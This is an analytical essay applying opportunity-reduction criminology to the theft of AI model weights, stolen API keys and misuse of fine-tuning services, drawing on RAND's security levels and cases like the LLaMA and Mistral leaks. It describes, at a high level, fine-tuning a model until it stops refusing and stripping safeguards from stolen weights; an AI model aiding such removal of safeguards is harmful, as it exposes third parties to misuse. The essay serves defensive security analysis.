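# Theft and misuse of AI model weights, API access and fine-tuning services, analysed with opportunity-reduction criminology

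## Opportunity theories of crime and the AI assets at issue

Opportunity-reduction criminology explains crime by the situation in which it happens: what there is to take, how easy it is to take, and who is watching. Its practical branch, situational crime prevention, tries to reduce crime by changing that situation rather than the offender's character. Criminologists in Britain and the United States developed the approach from the 1970s onwards, mostly by studying burglary, car theft and robbery. AI developers now need to protect the files that make up a trained model, the network access they sell to it and, in some cases, a service that trains the model further on a customer's data. How far the earlier research applies to these assets depends on which of their attributes attract which offenders, and on whether controls would reduce crime or only move it.

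### Targets, guardians and choices

The British side of the work began at the Home Office, the interior ministry, whose researchers had been studying how to reform young offenders. Their results on reform were discouraging, but Clarke (1997) recalls in *Situational Crime Prevention* that one finding stood out. Whether a boy ran away from a training school, or reoffended while living there, seemed to depend more on how the staff ran the school than on his personality or background. This suggested that crime in streets and shops might also depend more on how those places were run than on the offenders' personalities or backgrounds.

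Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published routine activity theory in the United States in 1979. They reasoned that a predatory crime needs a likely offender and a suitable target in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. A guardian is any person or system whose presence discourages a crime against the target. Police officers seldom fill this role. *Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) gives the examples of a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker, who may protect something unintentionally just by being nearby.

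Cohen and Felson took the supply of offenders as given, so in their theory crime can rise with no change in the number of criminals or in how badly they want to steal. They attributed the growth of American burglary in the 1960s to more homes standing empty during the day, because more women had paid jobs and more people lived alone, and to televisions becoming light enough to carry. Felson and Clarke call the weight of the smallest television sold each year the best predictor of that year's burglary rate. Two series that trend over the same years will correlate whatever the cause, so the correlation is better taken as an illustration than as proof.

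Whether a target is suitable depends on the offender's tastes, not the owner's. A thief will take a current pop CD from a record shop and leave a Beethoven CD of about the same price. Felson's criteria for suitability are value, inertia (roughly, weight), visibility and access. Clarke later made a longer list for stolen products, with the acronym CRAVED.

The rational choice perspective, which Clarke and Derek Cornish developed in the 1980s, describes how offenders make decisions. Clarke and Cornish assume that people commit crimes to get something, which may be money but may also be excitement, status or sex. Economists had modelled the criminal as a careful maximiser, but Clarke and Cornish's offender decides quickly and on poor information. He attends mostly to what is in front of him, so the chance of someone stopping him on the spot matters more to him than the sentence he might get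 next year. They also separate the decision to take up a kind of crime, which can stretch over months or years, from the decision to commit a particular one, which may take a few seconds. Researchers have tested the idea by driving burglars around and asking why they would pick one house over the next, and Clarke reports that such interviews have generally supported it.

A change in the situation can reduce crime without making it impossible. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* explains that would-be offenders differ in how much they value the proceeds. A small increase in difficulty is therefore enough to put off those who find a crime only just worth the trouble, while the most eager carry on. The argument takes the offender's wants as fixed and does not explain where they come from.

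### The five aims of situational prevention

Clarke defines situational prevention as a set of measures that are aimed at highly specific forms of crime, that alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and that work on the judgement of a wide range of offenders. His early lists had three aims: more effort, more risk, less reward. He and Ross Homel then added the removal of excuses, with tax evaders and drunk drivers in mind, since ordinary people who break such rules usually have a justification ready. Reducing provocation came last, after the psychologist Richard Wortley noticed that crowding and rudeness set off violence in prisons and pubs alike. The POP Center's *Crime Analysis for Problem Solvers in 60 Small Steps* (2016), a manual for police analysts, has examples of all five:

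- Raising effort. Post offices in London put screens across their counters, and robberies fell by about 40 percent.
- Raising risk. Security staff at an electronics warehouse in New Jersey began counting the video recorders and camcorders every day, so that a missing one would show up at once. Thefts by employees dropped by more than 80 percent.
- Reducing reward. The New York subway withdrew any newly cleaned car from service as soon as fresh graffiti appeared on it, and cleaned it again. Taggers no longer saw their work go past. The number of clean cars went from 400 in 1984 to 6,245 in 1989.
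- Reducing provocation. New York fixed the taxi fare from Kennedy Airport to Manhattan, which leaves driver and passenger with nothing to quarrel about.
- Removing excuses. When the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso suggested locking up people who urinated in the street, his pupil Enrico Ferri proposed building public toilets.

The categories overlap. A screen that slows a robber down also gives the police longer to arrive, and the manual advises readers not to worry about which category a measure belongs to. The figures call for more caution. Many of the standard examples come from Clarke's book, subtitled *Successful Case Studies*, and he chose its 23 cases from three or four times as many candidates. Although he discusses some failures in his introduction, figures like these show what a well-designed measure can do and are weak evidence of how the average measure performs.

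### Why the theories disagree about blocked crimes

Lombroso can stand for the other tradition. He looked for the cause of crime in the criminal, whom he considered an abnormal type. Most later criminologists replaced the biology with upbringing, poverty or bad company, but they still asked why some people become offenders and others do not. Clarke thinks this confuses two problems. Someone's inclination to steal does not fully explain why a theft took place, because a theft also needs something to steal and a moment when nobody is looking.

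The dispute matters in practice because of displacement, the movement of crime to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender after a control is introduced. If inclination is the real cause of crime, closing off one opportunity leaves that cause in place, and the offender should turn to another. The criminologist Geoffrey Barnes describes theories of this kind as "hydraulic", because pressure blocked at one point comes out at another. The POP Center's *Step 12* distinguishes two versions. In one, an urge to offend builds up until the person discharges it. In the other, a professional thief or an addict needs a certain income and will get it somehow.

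Under the rational choice perspective, an offender compares the blocked crime with everything else he could do, including nothing. If the next-best crime is more work, more dangerous or more repugnant to him, he may stop. Clarke points out that many people who would steal small things from an employer would never mug anyone. Much therefore depends on whether the amount of crime a person will commit is settled before he meets the opportunities. The number of good alternatives also matters. Critics have said that opportunities are practically infinite. Clarke replies that most homes are occupied for much of the day and contain only a few things worth stealing, and that a thief can store and sell only a limited number of goods.

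The best-known evidence on this point comes from suicide, where the motive is clearly strong. In 1958, 5,298 people killed themselves in England and Wales, 2,637 of them with domestic gas, which then contained a lethal amount of carbon monoxide. Suppliers moved to cleaner gas over the following years, and by 1975 there were 23 gas suicides and 3,693 suicides in total. Suicides by other means rose from 2,661 to 3,670, so some people may well have switched methods. But the total still fell by 1,605 while, as Felson and Clarke note, suicide was rising in other European countries.

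The argument is that if removing one easy method prevents suicides, it should prevent car thefts all the more, since the motives for theft are shallower. This does not necessarily follow, because a suicidal crisis can pass, while a professional thief has a continuing need for money. Aircraft hijacking is perhaps a closer parallel to determined crime. Hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began screening passengers and baggage in the early 1970s, though Clarke says only that screening contributed to the fall.

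### The three AI assets

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary computer files. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with the weights, some accompanying code and enough hardware can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models private, on servers that they own or rent from cloud companies. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models without having to steal them.

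Most customers of a closed model never handle the weights. They buy API access, which lets their software send requests over the network to the provider's computers and receive the model's answers. Each request includes an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password. The provider measures how much text goes in and out and charges the key's account, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account holder's expense. Because every request passes through the provider's computers, the provider can also add filters and monitoring, in addition to training the model to refuse harmful requests.

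A fine-tuning service lets customers pay to have a model altered. The customer uploads examples, such as a few thousand questions from its own clients with the replies it would like to have given, and the provider trains its model further on them. The customer then uses the altered version through the API, while the provider normally keeps the weights. A law firm may only want the model to write in its house style, but the extra training changes the weights and may also change how readily the model refuses requests.

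Routine activity theory, as Cohen and Felson stated it, requires offender and target to be in the same place, but someone using a stolen API key may be on another continent. In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) try to close this gap by finding digital equivalents for physical security. They compare passwords and firewalls to locks and fences, users who report illegal posts to watchful neighbours, and regularly patched software to a well-kept building. They also propose the "cyberplace", described by its location, state and function, as the equivalent of a street corner or car park. These comparisons are useful for sorting ideas, but they do not show that a measure that worked in a car park will work on a server.

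### Stealing the asset, stealing its use, using it as a tool

Felson and Clarke argue that each purpose for taking a car should be treated as a separate crime. Some thieves sell the car or break it up for parts, some only want to get home, and others need it for a robbery. People likewise want AI assets to sell them, to use them, or to commit another crime with them.

| Relation to the crime | With a car | With an AI asset |
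|---|---|---|
| The offender steals the asset | Takes a luxury car for resale | Copies a model's weights from the developer's servers |
| The offender steals its use | Drives home in someone else's car and leaves it there | Runs requests on another customer's API key |
| The offender uses it as a tool | Drives a getaway car | Has a model write messages for a fraud, or fine-tunes one until it will |

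Criminologists call a tool of the third kind a crime facilitator. The POP Center's *Step 34* gives trucks, telephones and firearms as examples, and a facilitator need not be stolen property at all, since a fraudster can open an account and pay for it. (Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, apply routine activity theory to AI agents that break rules on their own, which is a different question, because there the AI system stands in the offender's place.)

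A single case can fall under more than one row. English crime statistics used to separate stolen cars from cars taken without the owner's consent, but *Situational measures and mechanisms* notes that the distinction was hard to make in practice and has since been dropped. Likewise, someone may steal an API key to write malware with it, or steal weights to run the model without safeguards.

The relations are still worth keeping apart because they differ in who bears the loss and who has an incentive to act as guardian. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing to alert the developer. The holder of a stolen key at least gets a bill for the thief's usage. When the asset is used as a tool, the harm falls on a third party, the customer is the offender, and the provider may even be earning money from the account. The POP Center describes a similar pattern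 at petrol stations that let drivers fill up before paying, where owners may blame the thieves and expect the police to deal with them.

Controls are also specific to particular crimes. Felson and Clarke observe that an attendant at the exit of a multi-storey car park may prevent car theft but do little to protect bags in cars on the upper floors. Similarly, better protection for API keys would not stop a fraudster who pays for his own key.

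## What makes a product attractive to thieves

Clarke (1999), in *Hot Products*, tried to explain why thieves concentrate on so few things. In 1997, burglars in England and Wales took cash in 41 percent of the break-ins where they took anything, a video recorder in 35 percent and jewellery in 34 percent, and they left most of the household's possessions behind. Clarke called the favoured items hot products. He wanted to identify what they had in common so that manufacturers and police would know which new products to protect.

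### From VIVA to CRAVED

In a single paragraph in 1979, Cohen and Felson listed four criteria for a suitable target: value, inertia, visibility and accessibility (VIVA). They applied the list to people as well as property. Clarke had three objections to using it for theft. First, it had to fit every target of predatory crime, so it was too general to explain much about goods in particular. Second, it ignores why a thief wants an item, because Cohen and Felson left out motive to get away from theories that explained crime by class and social structure. Third, it covers only the moment of taking, but a product may tempt someone to steal it long before then, and afterwards the thief must hide it or find a buyer.

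Clarke's replacement has six attributes, whose initials spell CRAVED:

- Concealable: the thief can hide the item while taking it, and it will not give him away later. Car thieves seldom keep a Rolls-Royce for themselves, because one parked outside the thief's home would draw attention. Clarke also counts thefts that the owner fails to notice, such as a pound coin from a purse with plenty of money in it.
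- Removable: the thief can move it easily. Robbers used to hold up the wagons and trains that carried silver from Californian mines. They gave up when the silver began to travel in 600-pound lumps instead of small ingots.
- Available: the item exists in some numbers, and the thief can see it and get at it. Old cars tend to belong to people in poorer neighbourhoods, who more often park in the street with more offenders living nearby.
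- Valuable: it is worth something to this thief, in money if he means to sell it, in speed if he is a joyrider, or in status if he is a teenager who wants the right shoes.
- Enjoyable: it is pleasant to own or consume. Burglars prefer videos and televisions to food processors and microwave ovens, which may be just as valuable and just as easy to reach.
- Disposable: the thief can easily sell it.

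In CRAVED, "available" covers visibility and accessibility, and "removable" replaces inertia. The attributes that VIVA left out, concealable, enjoyable and disposable, mostly concern what the thief does with the item once he has it. In *Understanding Theft of 'Hot Products'*, a guide for police, Bowers and Johnson (2013) say that one attribute can be enough to make a product hot, and that the more attributes it has, the more thieves will want it.

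### How unevenly theft falls

The best figures are for cars, because insurers and governments know how many of each model are on the road. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which American insurers support, compares theft claims for nearly 300 models during their first three years. For 1993-95, claims were twenty times as frequent for the worst model as for the best. Cohen and Felson had earlier compared whole categories of goods, using American police figures for theft and the volume of each kind of product transported in a year. They put the risk for motor vehicles at about 220 times the risk for furniture and other non-electric household durables. This estimate is rough, and it reflects where goods are kept as well as what they are, since cars are often parked in the street overnight while furniture is kept indoors.

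Neither comparison separates one kind of thief from another. Clarke and Patricia Harris did so for 121 models sold in the United States in 1983-85. They combined theft rates, insurance claims and recovery rates to distinguish the cars that thieves stripped for parts, the cars they used for a while and abandoned, and the cars that never came back. These are the ranks of the three models that came top of a list, where 1 means most at risk:

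| Model | Stripped for parts | Used and abandoned | Never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Cabriolet | 1 | 26 | 77 |
| Buick Riviera | 34 | 1 | 66 |
| Mercedes 380SEL/500SEL | 8 | 100 | 1 |

Thieves who wanted a car to sell liked the Mercedes best, but it was nearly the last choice of joyriders, who liked fast American models. German cars with good radios ranked highest for stripping. Anyone scoring a car as "valuable" or "enjoyable" therefore has to decide first which kind of thief they have in mind.

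A product with no obvious appeal can also be hot because of what thieves want it for. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide by Bowers and Johnson describes American supermarkets that kept losing incense, decongestants, baby milk and drinking straws. Drug users could combine some of these to get high, make drugs with others, and use the rest to recover.

### Tests on shoplifted goods

Clarke derived CRAVED from lists of goods that he already knew thieves liked, so those lists cannot also test it. Smith (2014), in *Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods*, tested the model on 7,468 non-food products in 204 American supermarkets of one chain. Most retailers know only their total losses, which combine shoplifting with staff theft, supplier fraud and clerical errors. In this chain, shelf stockers looked for each missing item and logged it as a likely theft only after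 checking that it had not been sold, broken or left elsewhere in the shop. Smith divided each product's thefts in 2011 by its sales. On average, thieves took 4.5 items for every 100 sold, but the rate ranged from 0.04 for a pack of incontinence underwear to 48 for a small memory card.

The attributes themselves were harder to measure. Smith used a product's dimensions for "concealable", its price for "valuable", and a yes-or-no judgement about luxury for "enjoyable". For "disposable" he used the store's profit margin, reasoning that shops mark up what people most want. He left out "removable" because he had no figures for weight. The five measures together accounted for 29.6 percent of the variation in theft rates. Small size had the closest connection with theft, and nail, lip and eye cosmetics were among the most stolen types of product. Theft rates were higher where the shop carried fewer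 varieties of a product, the opposite of what "available" would predict. Smith suggests that thieves may go for one well-known brand among the many on offer.

CRAVED therefore has some predictive power here, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. This is probably due in part to the proxies used for its elements. A shoplifter does not know the profit margin on a lipstick, as Smith acknowledges, and the number of varieties on the shelf is an odd measure of how easily a thief can reach one.

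Smith also had to exclude goods that the stores had already put out of reach, including infant formula in locked cases and tobacco behind the counter. Clarke had anticipated this problem. Owners protect what thieves most want, so a list of the most stolen items reflects both what thieves want and what they can get, and a very attractive product may be missing from it because it is well guarded.

### Whether ease of sale decides the amount

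Clarke thinks that all six attributes help explain which products thieves take, but that how many they take may depend mainly on the last, ease of disposal. Habitual thieves probably commit a large share of thefts, and someone who steals for a living cannot use everything himself, so he can steal only as fast as he can sell. Cars fit this idea quite well. They are valuable, and in the 1990s were badly secured and unattended for most of the day, yet theft for profit was rarer than people assumed. Few thieves have anywhere to keep a car or anyone to sell it to. In one American study, car theft in a neighbourhood seems to have gone up after the police set up a fake business there that bought stolen cars.

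Quinn, Clare and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining offenders' longitudinal product-specific target selection*, tested the suggestion on eight models of games console, which differ little in size and weight. They counted the burglaries in Western Australia in which each model was stolen, month by month from 2012 to 2019. They compared these counts with second-hand prices from British advertisements, an estimate of the number of consoles in circulation based on worldwide sales, and the volume of Google searches for each console in Western Australia, which they used as a measure of ease of sale. Across the eight models, a 10 percent rise in searches was associated with about 5 percent more thefts in the same month. Within a model's lifetime, a higher price was not associated with more theft, although price did seem to matter in comparisons between models.

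This supports Clarke, but not very firmly. When Quinn and colleagues also controlled for the number of consoles in circulation, the link within the same month disappeared, and only a smaller one with a two-month delay remained. Search volume is also an ambiguous measure. People look up a console because it is fun or because they have just bought one, and a burglar may take it for the same reasons, without thinking about resale.

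### Trouble with the vocabulary

Smith and Quinn had data, but often there are none, especially for a new product, and someone has to score it by judgement. A European project called MARC tried this with consumer electronics. It asked 21 judges, from insurance, law enforcement and other fields, to rate 15 products on two checklists, one for vulnerability to theft, based on CRAVED, and one for security. The vulnerability scores hardly differed between products. The two ratings were meant to be independent, but each judge tended to give low security scores to the products he or she had rated vulnerable. This pattern disappeared when the project's researchers pooled the judges' scores, which suggests that the judges agreed on little.

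Ekblom and Sidebottom (2007), in *What Do You Mean, ‘Is It Secure?’*, argue that CRAVED conveys the idea of a hot product well, but that its wording is too much like a slogan for careful assessment. "Concealable" can mean that the thief can pocket the item or that the owner can hide it from him. The first meaning implies a higher risk of theft and the second a lower one. The MARC researchers had wondered whether a good brand name marked a product as expensive, enjoyable or disposable, or as none of these.

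Ekblom and Sidebottom propose a replacement that follows the theft through its stages. The thief seeks or sees the product, wants it, takes it and then realises its value by using, selling or misusing it. Each feature is listed under the stage where it makes a difference, so it can appear twice. For example, being hard to see protects a phone while the thief is looking for one, but helps him once it is in his pocket. "Vulnerable" means only that a thief can see the product and take it, not that he wants to. "Risk" covers both the probability of theft and the harm that follows, which may far exceed the price of the item if, for example, a stolen laptop lets someone into the owner's bank account or an employer's network. They also propose that judges rate a product for a stated setting, such as an averagely secure home and a burglar with average tools, instead of each imagining their own.

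This would remove several of the ambiguities, but judges might still disagree. Ekblom and Sidebottom offer the scheme as a proposal for discussion, and it needs to be tested as CRAVED was in MARC.

Even with clearer terms, it would be unsettled what sort of claim CRAVED makes. Smith quotes an earlier article, co-written by Clarke, that describes it as a useful starting point and not "a 'theory' of target choices, capable of falsification". That fairly describes how people have used it, since they can nearly always find an attribute to account for a given theft. For CRAVED to predict anything, the scorer has to fix the thief's purpose and score the products before looking at the theft figures, and include products that are already locked up.

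### Information as a hot product

In *Superhighway Robbery*, Newman and Clarke (2003) applied the model to electronic commerce. They argued that information is itself a hot product, because it is a main ingredient of everything in electronic commerce and is often what the criminal is after. Information seems to fit all six attributes. A file takes up no room and can sit under a dull name in an encrypted folder. It can be sent across the world in a moment from a server that is reachable day and night. Films, games and professional software are worth money, people enjoy having them, and a thief can find takers without a fence (a dealer in stolen goods).

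Among types of information, entertainment and popular software best fit the criteria for what attracts thieves. Most files would interest no thief. Information is about as broad a category as electrical goods, from which burglars take televisions but leave food processors. A model's weights, an API key and a fine-tuned model are all information, but they would score quite differently on these criteria.

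Copying is the greater difficulty. Clarke's "removable" assumes that the owner no longer has the stolen item, whereas a copied file stays where it was. His account of concealment comes close to this in places. Besides the pound coin, he mentions bricks and coal, which employees can pilfer because nobody knows exactly how much is in the heap, though taking some still makes the heap smaller. The daily count that exposed camcorder thefts in the New Jersey warehouse would not reveal that a file had been copied, so the owner has to watch for the act of copying or wait for the copy to turn up somewhere.

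The Office of Justice Programs' *Identity Theft Research Review* found that the longer it takes to discover the misuse of someone's personal details, the greater the loss and the smaller the chance of a successful prosecution. Delay may not cause all of this, because more skilful thieves may both take more and hide it better.

Someone with a copied file can sell it repeatedly, whereas a burglar who sells a television has to steal another. Copying therefore removes the limit that Clarke thought ease of disposal placed on habitual thieves. But every buyer can become a rival seller, and once the file is free to download nobody will pay for it. Recovering one copy in a police raid achieves little if others exist.

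### The product life cycle and the crime harvest

A product's appeal to thieves changes with its age. Felson distinguished four stages: innovation, growth, mass market and saturation. When a product is new, few people own one, and a stolen one is easy to recognise and hard to sell. Thefts should be most common during growth and the mass market, when many people own the product and many others want one. At saturation, almost everyone who wants the product has it, and new ones are cheap. A thief in an interview that Clarke cites said that a stolen video recorder used to fetch seventy or eighty pounds, but that seven years later he would have been lucky to get twenty, because shops were selling new ones for the old street price. Bowers and Johnson describe a British county where burglars moved from video recorders to DVD players between 1997 and 2003, as the recorders became cheap.

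The stages fit some products better than others. Quinn and colleagues point out that electronics manufacturers now replace their models so often that the category as a whole may never reach saturation. Each console has its own short cycle, which starts with high demand because buyers are waiting for it. In their data, theft of the two newest consoles rose as more homes acquired one, even while the second-hand price fell.

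Manufacturers tend to launch products with little thought for how criminals might exploit them, and alter the design only after a wave of crime. The criminologist Ken Pease called the crime committed before the redesign a crime harvest. Publicity can speed up the crime wave. Clarke thinks press reports about a simple way to get cash out of the London Underground's new ticket machines probably contributed to the thefts from them.

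The delay arises partly because victims, insurers and the police bear most of the cost of a theft, while the manufacturer may sell the victim a replacement. American car makers fought a 1984 law that required them to mark the main parts of the models most at risk, although marking cost less than five dollars a car. Clarke mentions the idea of sending manufacturers a notional bill for the public cost of thefts of their products. Bowers and Johnson report that some writers speak of "crime pollution", which they think whoever causes it should clean up. Bowers and Johnson also think it unfair to say that manufacturers always neglect the problem, and cite the iPad, which had encryption and remote wiping built in.

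Redesigning a physical product to prevent theft eventually works even if it is done late, because the unprotected units wear out and lose their value. A copied file does not wear out, although it may go out of date. A developer who adds protection after someone has copied the file can therefore protect only later versions.

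## Model weights as a target of theft

Smith could check his scores against a year of thefts from 204 supermarkets, but anyone scoring model weights has almost no thefts to check against and must rely on the files themselves, where they are held and who might want them. The most important case is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, whose developer has kept the weights private.

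### Moving, reaching and hiding the file

The large size of model weights can make them harder to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, estimates that frontier models reach terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and will keep growing, which makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. Californian mine owners similarly shipped their silver in 600-pound lumps so that robbers would struggle to carry it away. But several terabytes fit on a portable drive, so weights are hard to remove only while the owner controls the ways out, for instance by limiting how much data may leave a server.

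A developer cannot keep the weights file locked away, because the model has to answer customers all day. RAND lists five settings that need protection: training, research, the developer's own use, the public API, and installations that other organisations run themselves. *CloakLM*, a 2026 paper on protecting weights in use, adds that providers serve customers from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations, and that the same file stays in service, unchanged, for millions of requests. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave unreleased weights to nobody except its partner Microsoft. In *Security*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI put online, the speaker says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

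Unlike a television that a burglar can see through a window, weights are out of sight to nearly everyone, so their availability to thieves depends mainly on how many people can work with them directly. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about how many people should have this access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer cuts the number to "the low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests easing the conflict with software that lets staff use a model without being able to copy it.

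A thief can hide a stolen model by running it on a private machine, where outsiders cannot see it. If he lets strangers use it, they may recognise its answers. A developer can also put a hidden mark in the copies it hands out, as the French company Mistral did with one that later leaked.

### High value, few buyers

RAND quotes training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading closed models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids this expense. According to RAND, besides the weights, the thief needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

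Hardware is a bigger obstacle for a hobbyist, who lacks the machines to run a large stolen model, than for a large company or a government, which has them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), but that figure assumes a suitable set of machines. The weights of a two-terabyte model alone would fill the memory of ten AI chips with 200 gigabytes each.

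Training cost is also a poor guide to what a thief could get for the file, because hardly anyone could buy it. A buyer would need the hardware, engineers who could use it, and a willingness to keep the source secret from customers, staff and courts. Most companies with the hardware and engineers have too much to lose, and an intelligence service might prefer to steal the weights itself. The seller can hardly prove that the file is genuine without handing it over, and he cannot convince a buyer that he will not sell it again, since he still has a copy.

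Clarke thought the amount of theft depends mainly on how easily thieves can sell the goods. If he is right, professional thieves should mostly leave weights alone and take the hardware instead, and there are signs that they do. In October, Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, reported expert estimates that thieves had taken over $100 million worth of components since June. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, describes organised criminals pursuing the same equipment. Stolen chips are easy to sell because they work for any buyer with a computer to put them in, and a thief can sell a truckload in small lots.

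A thief can get round the shortage of buyers in two ways. The first is to demand money from the developer in return for not publishing the file. The developer needs no extra hardware and has an obvious reason to pay, but it would get only a promise, because the thief could keep a copy. The second is not to sell at all. A state can use the model itself, and someone who wants attention can give it away. A shortage of buyers should mean fewer thefts, but it offers little protection against states and attention-seekers.

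For this reason weights may never become a hot product in the strict sense, meaning something thieves take far more often than other things. Ekblom and Sidebottom's definition of risk suits weights better because it includes harm as well as probability. A car thief has to steal more cars to do more damage, but one copy of a model's weights can be enough for every later misuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that whoever obtained the weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

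### Three offenders

The scores change with the thief's purpose, as they did for the Mercedes and the Cabriolet. These are judgements for three offenders:

| Attribute | State service that uses the model in secret | Rival company that builds it into a product | Insider or hobbyist who publishes it for status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealable | High | Low once customers and staff are involved | Low for the copy, but he need hide only his name |
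| Removable | High, with time and equipment | Medium | High for an insider, low for an outsider |
| Available | Medium | Low without inside help | High for an insider, low for an outsider |
| Valuable | High | High, less the cost of discovery | Little money, much attention |
| Enjoyable | Low | Low | High |
| Disposable | Irrelevant | Low, since it must disguise the source | High, since he gives it away |

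The MARC judges disagreed about consumer electronics, and judges would no doubt disagree about some of these entries. The differences between the columns are probably more reliable than any single score.

For a state, the value of the weights depends on how far behind it is. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that a successful theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cites estimates that Chinese AI was seven to ten months behind American AI at the time of publication. If those estimates were right, stealing the best released American model would have saved China months. Stealing an unreleased model could save more if it were further ahead. A state might also want to study a rival's model for weaknesses, whatever the gap.

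A rival company has the most to lose from discovery, and also has good alternatives. It can train its own model on another model's answers, which US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). It can also seek the methods instead of the finished model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to its work on weights, notes that these methods are not stored in one file and that a brief conversation may be enough to pass some of them on. Offenders who compare their options, as Clarke and Cornish describe, would often choose one of these over the weights. The exception is a company whose government would shield it from lawsuits, which would behave much like the state in the first column.

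Enjoyment hardly matters to states and companies, but it may be most of the attraction for hobbyists. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, enthusiasts soon had its smaller versions running on laptops and phones, partly to see whether they could. For leakers, the reward is probably having the model first. Money matters little to them, so the lack of a market does not deter them, but the prospect of losing their jobs and reputations might. An employee who believes the developer can trace a copy to him has a reason not to leak it that an intelligence officer abroad lacks.

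### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attackers into five categories by what they can do, each with all the abilities of the ones before it. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the category of attacker that a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they are |
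|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who try targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers, and capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
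| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states care about most |

RAND defines the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the others, requiring only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most such operations. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 its researchers thought SL5 was impossible at the time, and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

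The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on basic points about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed most where ordinary security experience is greatest, so the two lower levels are better supported than the two upper ones.

RAND's scale and CRAVED serve different purposes but partly complement each other. RAND puts an angry employee and a crime syndicate in one category because defending against either takes a similar investment, although it says that the necessary measures only partly overlap. In CRAVED terms they have little in common, because the syndicate needs a buyer and the employee does not. A state's place on RAND's scale also depends on its motive. The same intelligence service may make a routine attempt, which SL4 should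 stop, or a top-priority one, which calls for SL5. If models become more valuable to governments, more attempts are likely to be top-priority, even if no government's abilities improve.

### Where the developers stand

Bengio and colleagues found that some developers had committed to securing their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others had made no public commitment. Some commitments are conditional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety plans, quotes one developer that will adopt measures based on RAND's only if its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. It would then make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers "and eventually state-level actors". The assessment gave this developer zero for quantitative security thresholds because its plan had none.

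Outsiders cannot easily check these statements of intent. The time and staff a company commits to security are better evidence of how it rates its own protection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from training to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Critics doubt the company's motives, but by announcing the delay it at least conceded that its existing protection was not good enough for the next model.

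None of this meets SL5. RAND called that level unattainable, and two years later *AI Security Priorities* still described protection against the most capable attackers as one of the hardest problems in AI security.

### Known leaks and unknown thefts

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, making the weights available to anyone. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model that testers soon suspected was Mistral's. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a version of an older model and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer. RAND regards at least one of these leaks, and arguably both, as the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best.

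Neither leak seems to have required a break-in, since the developers had already given the weights to outsiders. This suggests that people with legitimate copies deserve as much attention as hackers. Nobody sold the files either, which fits the argument about buyers. Two cases are too few to establish either point, though, and neither model was as closely guarded as the unreleased models of 2026.

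By December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, there was still no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. Other incidents can look similar in the headlines:

- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the lapse did not expose any weights.
- In April outsiders gained unauthorised use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. They could send it requests, which is theft of access.
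- A US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The files concerned the chips and software of Google's AI data centres. This is the clearest insider case, and it fits the view that a rival may want the methods more than the model.

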